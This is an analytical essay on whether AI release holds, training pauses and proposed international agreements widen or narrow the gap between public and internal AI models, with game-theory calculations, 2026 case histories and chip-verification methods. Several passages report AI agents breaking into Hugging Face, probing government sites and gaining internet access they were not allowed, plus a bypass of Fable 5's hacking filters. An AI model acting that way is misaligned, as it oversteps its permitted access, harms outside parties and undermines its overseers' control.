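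Players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma have a reason to cheat. If they expect to keep meeting, the threat of losing future cooperation can hold them to a promise. Let *c* be what a member gets each round when everyone cooperates, *d* what it gets in a round when it cheats and the others don't, and *p* what it gets each round after the others respond by abandoning the agreement. The member values each round at δ times the one before it, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. (This δ has nothing to do with the one for the spread of knowledge.)

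Cooperating forever is worth *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* + …, which adds up to *c*/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth *d* now and *p* in every later round, or *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

δ ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*)

Gan's example has payoffs of 3.2 for cheating successfully, 2.5 for cooperating and 1.0 for an open race. Gan uses them for a single period of decisions, but if they were the payoffs in each round of a repeated game, the threshold for cooperation would be 0.7/2.2, or about 0.32. A member would then keep its promise as long as it valued the next round at least about a third as much as the present one, which requires little patience. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) states a similar result for contracts between any two agents. If they are patient enough, both can comply, provided that everyone is sure to notice a violation and each believes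 the other would stop cooperating in response.

A release hold meets these two requirements fairly well. If a company sells a model to the public, its rivals will notice the same day. They can respond by releasing their own withheld models, and would be glad to because it earns them money. The company that cheated therefore gains little more than a short period of extra sales. A company could still cheat gradually, for instance by admitting more and more "selected partners" until its limited release is almost public, but a clear definition of public release would prevent much of this.

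An internal sprint, in which a member secretly trains or uses stronger models than the agreement allows, is harder to notice. If the others need *k* rounds to find out, the cheat collects *d* for all of them and the condition becomes

δ^*k* ≥ (*d* − *c*) / (*d* − *p*)

With rounds of one month and Gan's payoffs, the minimum discount factor rises as follows:

| Months until the others find out | Minimum monthly discount factor |
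|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

Even 0.91 isn't demanding by ordinary financial standards, because few businesses value next month's income 9% less than this month's. Slow detection alone therefore need not ruin an agreement. But the discount factor also includes the chance that there will be a next round. If a company sees a 10% chance each month that the agreement collapses, or that a rival reaches a lead nobody can overcome, its discount factor is at most 0.90 however patient it is, so it couldn't be trusted to comply if detection took a year.

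The formula also implies that members' promises become harder to sustain as outsiders approach the members' level. A member that withholds a model then loses as many sales as before but keeps less from the public, so *c* falls. If *c* drops from 2.5 to 1.5 and nothing else changes, the minimum discount factor rises from 0.32 to 0.77. If cooperating becomes no better than an open race, the minimum rises to 1 and no member has a reason to stay.

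### What a decisive lead does to the threat

The calculation assumes that punishment leaves a cheat worse off than cooperating would have. Normally, a member that cheats gains for a month and then loses from the others' response. But *p* is higher for the cheat if the sprint gives it such a lead that the response barely matters, perhaps because its models now do its research and the others can't catch up. Raising *p* from 1.0 to 2.0 raises the minimum discount factor for immediate detection from 0.32 to 0.58, and raising *p* to 2.4 takes it to 0.88. Once *p* reaches 2.5, the cheat does as well after being punished as it would have by cooperating, so the threat of punishment can't make it keep the agreement, however patient it is.

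The result for repeated games is less reassuring about AI development than about release, because developing a model in secret might win the whole race, while selling one early is unlikely to.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gave players a similar choice. In each round, a player developed either safely, moving one step at a cost of 1, or unsafely, moving one and a half steps. Each round had a prize of 4, and the whole race had a prize of 100. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and the round prizes totalled about 36. The main finding was that falling behind drove players to develop unsafely. This suggests that the member of an agreement most likely to cheat is the one that thinks it is losing, although these players had an unusually strong reason to worry about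 falling behind, because the final prize was worth almost three times all the round prizes combined.

Gan's model treats a breach by a country as a single gamble instead of a repeated game. A country that starts cheating can't stop, and inspectors may or may not find out while there is still time to respond. To deter cheating, they must have at least a 32% chance of catching it in time. If the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspections that would expose a breach after 31 months on average are enough. Two years into a pause, the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch up, so inspections have to work about twice as fast, and in the example they then cost more than either country gains from cooperating. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

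A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating leave a country worse off on average, but a country that cheats anyway still goes undetected 68% of the time. Governments that believe a breach could be catastrophic would presumably want a much higher chance of detection.

Gan says no evidence guides the values the example assigns to survival and control, so the 18.9 months shouldn't be taken as a forecast. In the example, being overtaken also counts as a serious loss in itself. In the underlying simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something important.

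### Whether withholding models makes companies race

An agreement might combine a release hold with a development limit, and the two can interfere with each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop their models while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the better firm's model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms can race or *pace* themselves by moving no faster than safety research allows.

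If the disaster risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, pacing can last but permanent racing can't. At intermediate risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model and deploying it. The rival can't see the model during this delay, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before the other reacts. At intermediate risk, pacing can then last only if the delay is short enough.

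Their formula for the longest tolerable delay has a simple solution if the disaster rate is constant whenever models are ahead of safety research. With the profit and discounting values from one of the paper's examples, no delay is short enough at a disaster rate below 0.5, and any delay is tolerable at a rate of 1 or more. Between those rates, the longest tolerable delay is about seven times longer at 0.9 than at 0.6. So firms that think the danger is only moderate would need to see each other's models quickly.

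The delay in this model is the release lag. A release hold lengthens that lag, which removes one of the ways members can tell whether others are respecting a development limit. They would then need another way to observe each other's internal models. The model assumes that an internal AI model earns nothing and endangers nobody until it is deployed, but critics of delay believe nearly the opposite. If internal use is dangerous, a secret sprint also puts the cheater at risk sooner, which might discourage cheating. If internal use speeds up research, the benefit of cheating is larger than the model assumes.

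A related argument is that firms race for private leads. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that each want to arrive first and each bear only part of the risk their speed creates. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At a common speed chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one company adopts the slower speed, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

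If all three companies instead published their research findings immediately, they would slow to the common speed without any rule, because none could get ahead. Delaying publication would bring back part of the reason to race. This counts only indirectly against a large gap, because the result depends on companies publishing their methods, and selling access to a finished AI model doesn't do that. The theoretical model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and the strength of competition was then adjusted to fit them.

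A release hold could also weaken the race by making it less profitable to finish first. In Gan's model, when arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the market by half as much, companies cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. A rule that stopped the first company to finish from selling its model before the others might have some of this effect if the companies are racing for sales. But if they mainly want to use the model internally, for example to build its successor, a release hold barely reduces their incentive to finish first.

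## What happened when releases or training were halted in 2026

Between June and December 2026, the American government restricted new models from two companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic each interrupted some of their own training. None of these halts came from an agreement, but each stopped one part of a company's work while other parts continued. They therefore provide a rough test of whether withholding models widens the capability gap between released and internal models, and whether stopping training narrows it.

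| Halt | Who decided | What stopped | Length | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | access for foreign nationals, and in practice for all customers | 19 days for Fable 5, 14 for the first Mythos 5 partners | barred for some foreign staff |
| GPT-5.6, June to July | OpenAI, at the government's request | general release | 13 days | no known limit |
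| OpenAI, July to August | OpenAI | some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | two weeks, longer for the largest run | partly stopped |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI | training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 6 to 11 days | largely stopped |
| Anthropic, from November | Anthropic | pretraining of its next flagship model | at least six weeks planned | apparently unaffected |

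### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The order applied worldwide and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off all customers because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

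The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's hacking filters. Lutnick also warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes Fable 5 as briefly the most powerful AI model widely available to consumers. When Anthropic withdrew it, the public had to go back to older models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's own best model remained just as capable. The capability gap between public and internal models therefore grew overnight by the difference between Fable 5 and the next best public model.

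The order also restricted internal use, but only for some people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the order covered the company's foreign employees, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) interprets it the same way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules don't count citizens or lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons, so those employees could still use both models. A second letter, on 26 June, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign staff, which implies that the first letter had applied to them.

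It is unclear how many employees lost access, or whether the others kept using the models while customers couldn't. The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic could keep working on other models, and by mid-July its staff were using the more capable Model 2. The June action was therefore mostly a release hold, though it also barred some staff from using the models for two weeks.

The legal case for restricting staff may be stronger than the one for restricting customers. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a customer who sends a prompt and gets an answer probably has not received any technology, because the customer never sees the model's weights or code. An employee who works directly with the weights probably has received it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged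 the order on similar grounds, a week before the government lifted the controls.

Access came back in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter of 26 June let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, after the Commerce Department had considered the "diversion risks". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Mythos partners. For a few days, then, some American organisations had access to Mythos that foreign ones lacked.

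Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Customers therefore got back a slightly less useful model than the one they had lost, while nothing suggests that Anthropic's staff had to use the same filter.

The withdrawal did much less to keep hacking ability from the public. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit only one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. If the result is right, people could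 still use other models to do what had caused the alarm, even though the order withheld Fable 5's general ability from everyone.

Anthropic warned that withdrawing every model with a flaw like this would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It says no company can currently make a model fully resistant to such techniques. It proposed instead to score each technique partly by how much it lets a user do beyond what other available tools allow. A rule based on that score would depend on the capability gap, so it could treat a model with a large lead more strictly and would relax as public models caught up.

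### GPT-5.6 and the days when two companies held back

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June, the same day the government allowed the first partners to regain access to Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for this, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at around 20. The Information reported that Altman told staff that week he considered a limited preview the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible. GPT-5.6 became available to everyone on 9 July.

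The legal basis was different from the one in Anthropic's case. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government up to 30 days of early access (Fortune, 2026), and it ruled out compulsory licensing. A White House official told Axios that companies alone decide when to release (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). But the government making the request had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best product, so OpenAI probably didn't feel entirely free to refuse.

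OpenAI's post mentions no limit on internal use, so the preview was a 13-day release hold. The government may not have caused all of that delay. OpenAI gave its own reason for releasing in phases: tests can't capture every way people might use a much more capable model.

From 26 June to 1 July, the public had neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6. If only one company had held back, customers could have bought the other's model, and the capability gap would have grown much less or not at all. After Fable 5 returned, withholding GPT-5.6 widened the gap only by as much as GPT-5.6 was better than Fable 5. Those five days are the closest that two leading developers have come to a joint release hold. The overlap occurred because one government was dealing with each company separately, and it ended as soon as the government settled with one of them.

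### Late releases in Europe

Governments can also delay releases unintentionally. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for the UK.

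The report counts 68 such cases, roughly the sum of the EU and UK figures, so a model that came late to both places probably counts twice. Using public sources, it tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 cases and other problems, such as compute shortages or missing language support, as the main cause of nine. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially for models that handle images, audio or live video. There was no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and regulators couldn't yet enforce them.

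These delays rarely affected the most capable model at the time. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, and only for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, since developers there could build on the model from the start. Companies also kept selling the delayed models elsewhere and using them internally. A rule in one region therefore delayed access for people there but barely changed how far companies were ahead of the public overall.

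The comparison measures each delay against the American launch, so it would show no delay if a European rule led a company to postpone a model everywhere. An international agreement would presumably postpone releases everywhere too, so the low European percentages are weak evidence of how long such an agreement could delay a release.

In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies' public releases came late to the EU or UK. The report suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own regulation, and cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

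### Why a pause in training acts more slowly

Withdrawing a model changes the gap the same day, while a training pause takes longer to affect it because it only stops the internal frontier from rising.

Take again a company that gains 15 points a year and has a release lag of four months, which gives a gap of 5 points. The company stops training for two months but goes on releasing the models it already has:

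| Months since the pause began | Best internal model | Best public model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 2, training resumes | 100 | 97.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 102.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 105 | 100 | 5 |

The gap halves while the public catches up. It returns to its old size once the company has released every model it trained before the pause and customers have to wait for new ones. If the company had stopped releasing for those two months but continued training, the gap would have grown to 7.5 points.

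At this rate, an 11-day training pause narrows the gap by about 0.5 points, a two-week pause by 0.6 and a six-week pause by 1.7. These changes are too small to detect in the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a single model's score can easily be uncertain by three points. Withdrawing a public model that is 5 points better than the next best one immediately widens the gap by 5 points, as much as a four-month training pause could narrow it.

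The example also assumes that the pausing company has the best internal model. If OpenAI stops training while Anthropic has a better model internally, OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, but the gap between the best internal model anywhere and the best public one doesn't shrink.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and it saw early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post.

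OpenAI stopped only some internal use. Immediately after the break-in, it paused any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately. As of 18 August, a significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products and some other research continued throughout.

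Because the halt covered models that OpenAI meant to sell, it slowed the public's access as well as the company's own progress. OpenAI was also delaying Astra's launch in the same weeks. The pause and the delay push the gap in opposite directions, and there are no measurements to show which effect was larger. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning but not, as far as its post shows, pretraining. A company that pauses only post-training can accumulate base models to finish later and so recover some of the lost time.

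The new security measures may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. The company estimates that monitoring model use adds about 20% to the computing required. If total computing stays fixed, about 83% of it is left for the work itself, so over a year the monitored workloads lose the equivalent of two months. OpenAI can buy more chips to make up the difference, and lost computing time isn't the same as lost progress.

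The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that training run and later halted all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models (quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October.

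IT之家, citing OpenAI's 18 November policy post, reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which matches the time from the incident to the restart. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) places the decision to halt development on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed some earlier incidents. The wider pause may therefore have lasted only about six days.

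This halt disrupted internal use more than any other in 2026. Without tools, a model can still answer questions, but it can't work as a coding agent or run experiments. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* says that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, which implies that internal use had stopped. The article gets the date of the incident wrong, but on this point it matches OpenAI's own description of what it paused. For about a week, OpenAI's researchers may have had access to little more than customers could buy.

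OpenAI kept using some models while training was paused. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training. A company that pauses training to improve its security may well need its best models for that work, so a complete halt is unlikely in practice.

OpenAI expects to pause again and has made it easier to do so. IT之家 describes a new "control room" that can cut off research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. In September, staff took two and a half hours after the first alert to shut the test down by hand.

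Despite both pauses, OpenAI's November figures still showed a gap between GPT-6.2 and its next internal model, as thezvi noted. This is expected, since the pauses were too short to eliminate even a one-month lead.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's interruptions over the summer are harder to reconstruct. According to Exame, the company said in November that it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models access to the internet. The suspension restricted evaluation and probably had little effect on how fast Anthropic's models improved.

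The company's later delay was more substantial. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better evidence of alignment before training a more capable generation of models. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January.

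This halt comes closest to a limit on development, because pretraining determines how good the next generation can be, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models and released Fable 5.2 in the same month. But smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time. If researchers find a better training method in those six weeks, the flagship model may arrive late but be more capable than it would have been. Moving engineers to safety work could matter more than the six-week delay, since they will presumably still be working on safety after January.

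### What other developers did meanwhile

Rivals kept releasing models during these halts:

- While Fable 5 was off the market in June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 attracted attention as a cheaper alternative, according to gmagazine's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 on July 1*.
- During the GPT-5.6 preview, Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, about when OpenAI's first restrictions began. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's haste.
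- Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, but only for selected users.
- OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, the month in which Anthropic postponed its pretraining, and added a version of Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November.

None of these developers could have trained a frontier model from scratch in response to a halt of a few weeks; the models they released had been under way for months. The releases show that customers quickly find other suppliers when one company stops, but not whether a longer halt would lead rivals to step up training or, as some supporters of a slowdown hope, to slow down too.

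Most of the rivals in the list are also American, and several would be obvious members of any agreement. The only Chinese model listed, GLM-5.2, was still well behind the best closed models, so it gave Fable's former customers a substitute without closing the gap.

No halt in 2026 applied to both American and Chinese developers. The Commerce Department's order covered only Anthropic, the request about GPT-5.6 covered only OpenAI, and each training pause covered only the company that chose it. In September Trump said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Chinese developers therefore never had to decide whether to stop when the Americans did, and American developers never stopped together long enough to show how fast their lead would shrink. If followers are seven months behind, even Anthropic's planned six-week pause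 would use up only about a fifth of that lead.

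## Proposed agreements, their effect on the gap and how they could be checked

Unlike the halts of 2026, several proposals would bind all the leading developers at once, for months or even decades. They are mainly meant to slow a race or gain time for safety work, and any change in the gap between released and internal models would be a side effect.

### A growing interval between releases

The mildest proposal only limits how often a company may launch a new model. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a minimum time between one company's frontier releases. The minimum would grow by about two weeks after each release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The rule would cover only models above an agreed level of ability or compute. Companies would use the extra time for outside testing, and could shorten the intervals if a developer outside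 the agreement raced ahead. A company that starts with a launch every six weeks would need nine launches, or almost three years, to reach 24 weeks.

The rule would tend to widen the gap, because staff keep getting better models between launches. Suppose a company gains 15 ECI points a year and needs four weeks to prepare each release. Just after a launch, the public is about 1.2 points behind the company's staff. By the next launch, the gap grows to 2.9 points if launches are six weeks apart and 8.1 points if they are 24 weeks apart.

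But customers can buy from several companies. If four equally good developers each launch every 24 weeks, on evenly spaced dates, a new frontier model still comes out every six weeks and the gap never exceeds 2.9 points. So the interval matters mainly when one company is well ahead of the others, or when all launch at about the same time.

According to the post, Chinese companies might join because a delay of a week or two per quarter would do little harm to a developer that is already months behind, and because a slower American frontier would be easier to catch. The second reason is doubtful. The rule slows releases but not training, so an American company could keep improving its internal models at full speed. A Chinese developer that distills American models would also get access to them later.

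### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a scheme that depends on what models can do instead of on the calendar. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
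4. The developer investigates the model and adds safety measures.
5. Everyone resumes work once the agreed safety thresholds are met.

During a pause, developers would also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models already on sale. They can't restrict access to open-weight models, so members would have to stop releasing frontier models with open weights.

The scheme could bind companies through public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products, but Alaga and Schuett think that sending the notifications through a third party, such as the shared auditor, might avoid some of this difficulty.

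A pause of this kind would hold the gap steady at first, because both the best internal model and the best public model would stop improving. Withdrawing similar public models would widen the gap at once, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did. Staff might not benefit much from the wider gap, though, because Alaga and Schuett want the dangerous model contained, for example on computers with no outside connection.

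Developers have since carried out parts of the scheme on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused training in the summer of 2026 after their own internal models hacked outsiders, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). No developer is known to have taken the third step, which is to stop because a rival's model failed a test. Alaga and Schuett also did not specify how bad a test result must be to require a pause or which models count as similar, and a rival told to stop would probably dispute both.

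### A treaty that stops large training runs

The most detailed draft is much stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to prevent AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until someone knows how to build it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction. Their main limits count training compute:

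| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Any other run above 10^22 FLOP | allowed with approved methods, if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both agree |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed |

The limits would bind every member state from the day the treaty took effect. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto. Within 120 days, members would have to place every large group of AI chips in a declared site open to inspection. A group is large if it has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (16 H100-equivalents), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

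A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it, and training Kimi K2.5 later took almost six times as much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. They would also restrict research into such methods.

The treaty would limit training but not the use of existing models, so it would preserve the gap. A company with a finished but unreleased model could keep using it, and no other member could lawfully train an equal. Its lead could last for decades, unless the company released the model or the treaty required it to. Companies would therefore have a strong reason to finish training their best models before the treaty takes effect. Negotiators could partly prevent this by deciding in advance what happens to models that are still internal on that date.

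How long the frozen gap lasts also depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a joint American and Chinese pause would give perhaps a couple of years before anyone else did. At 15 points a year, followers would limit the gap to about 7.5 points in the first case and about 30 in the second. These are rough estimates from 2025, but they suggest that China's membership would matter far more than a slightly stricter rule. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency.

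### A limit on the perplexity score

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements instead of training compute. Developers could exceed them only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal does not settle the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Exame points out that the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants companies to adopt. Altman backed the idea, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had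 agreed to it.

An advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that better training methods don't weaken the limit. A developer can also score a model's snapshots during training and stop before the model exceeds the limit. That isn't possible for many other abilities because, as PYMNTS notes, companies often discover what a model can do only after they have built it.

Once the best internal models reached the limit, they would stop improving in pretraining. If companies kept releasing models, the released ones would catch up within one release lag, closing the gap. But a company could still build a large internal lead through post-training gains that perplexity doesn't measure. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover those gains.

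The limit would also give companies near the ceiling a reason to want slightly lower test scores, when they normally want high ones. If the test consisted mainly of code, a developer could train on less code and still improve the model in biology or persuasion. An outside examiner would therefore need secret texts from many fields and direct access to the model's probabilities.

### Slowing the pace, and releasing before research use

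In September, Pachocki had already written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader plan in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Its three steps are outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments worldwide. The plan calls for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to TechCrunch, as quoted by The Vanguard USA.

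Evaluators inside a company wouldn't directly change the gap, but slower progress would. If every developer improved at 7.5 points a year instead of 15 and kept the same release lag, the gap would eventually halve. If only the members slowed, outsiders who started 8.75 points behind would catch up in 14 months, compared with seven months if the members stopped completely.

The plan sets no particular speed, and neither does "Pacing the Frontier", a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement asks the American government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but does not call for a pause. The signatories disagree about what these tools should be. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good,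 but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

Governments would also have to agree on who the rules apply to. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying China wouldn't join one. Chinese state television said the United States must first show that its rules bind its own companies equally. The Center for American Progress notes that American restrictions on releases exempted Chinese open-weight models. Rules like these restrict the leading developers but let their closest followers release any model they have.

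*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests the opposite of a release hold, that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them in their own research. The suggestion is addressed to companies in general, and no group of them has adopted it as a joint rule. It would close the gap for the models that matter most to a race, since insiders and outsiders could start using them for research at the same time.

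However, a company could easily follow the letter of this rule and keep its advantage by putting filters on AI research in the public model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. The rule would have to require companies to offer a model as good at AI research as their internal one, perhaps only to verified researchers, at a price those researchers could afford. The leading company would then be giving its best research tool to its rivals, so it would be unlikely to agree unless they had to do the same.

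| Proposal | Rule | Trigger | Whom it binds | Likely effect on the capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing release interval | minimum time between launches | each frontier release | companies that join | widens, but only slightly if several companies are level |
| Coordinated pausing | stop training and releasing similar models | a model fails a danger test | companies that join, or all of them by law | holds; widens if public models are withdrawn |
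| Treaty draft | no training above 10^24 FLOP | none, applies from the start | member states and their companies | holds while owners keep finished models internal |
| Perplexity limit | no model beyond an agreed score | a model nears the score | developers that join | closes in pretraining, may reopen through post-training |
| Amodei's three steps | evaluators inside companies, then an agreed pace | not fixed | companies, later states | narrows if all slow down together |
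| Release before research use | public gets the model first | a model can nearly automate AI research | companies that adopt it | closes for those models |

### What is easy to see

Anyone can check whether a company has released a model. The post on release intervals lists this as one of the main advantages of its scheme, since independent groups could track compliance from public release dates alone. They would still need agreed tests to decide which releases count. Otherwise, a company might improve a model through many small updates and call none of them a frontier release.

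Release dates don't show what a company has trained or how it uses its models. To check those, inspectors would mostly start with chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking that chips at declared sites are used within the rules.

They think the first task is manageable today because so few companies make the essential parts. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre and halt production wherever they couldn't follow it.

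### Finding chips that already exist

The chips that companies already own are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but had located data centres holding only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten think something like a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

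Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. This is only one study, and it used public images, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

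Electricity records are similarly limited, because a 10-megawatt data centre draws steady power day and night, as do cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

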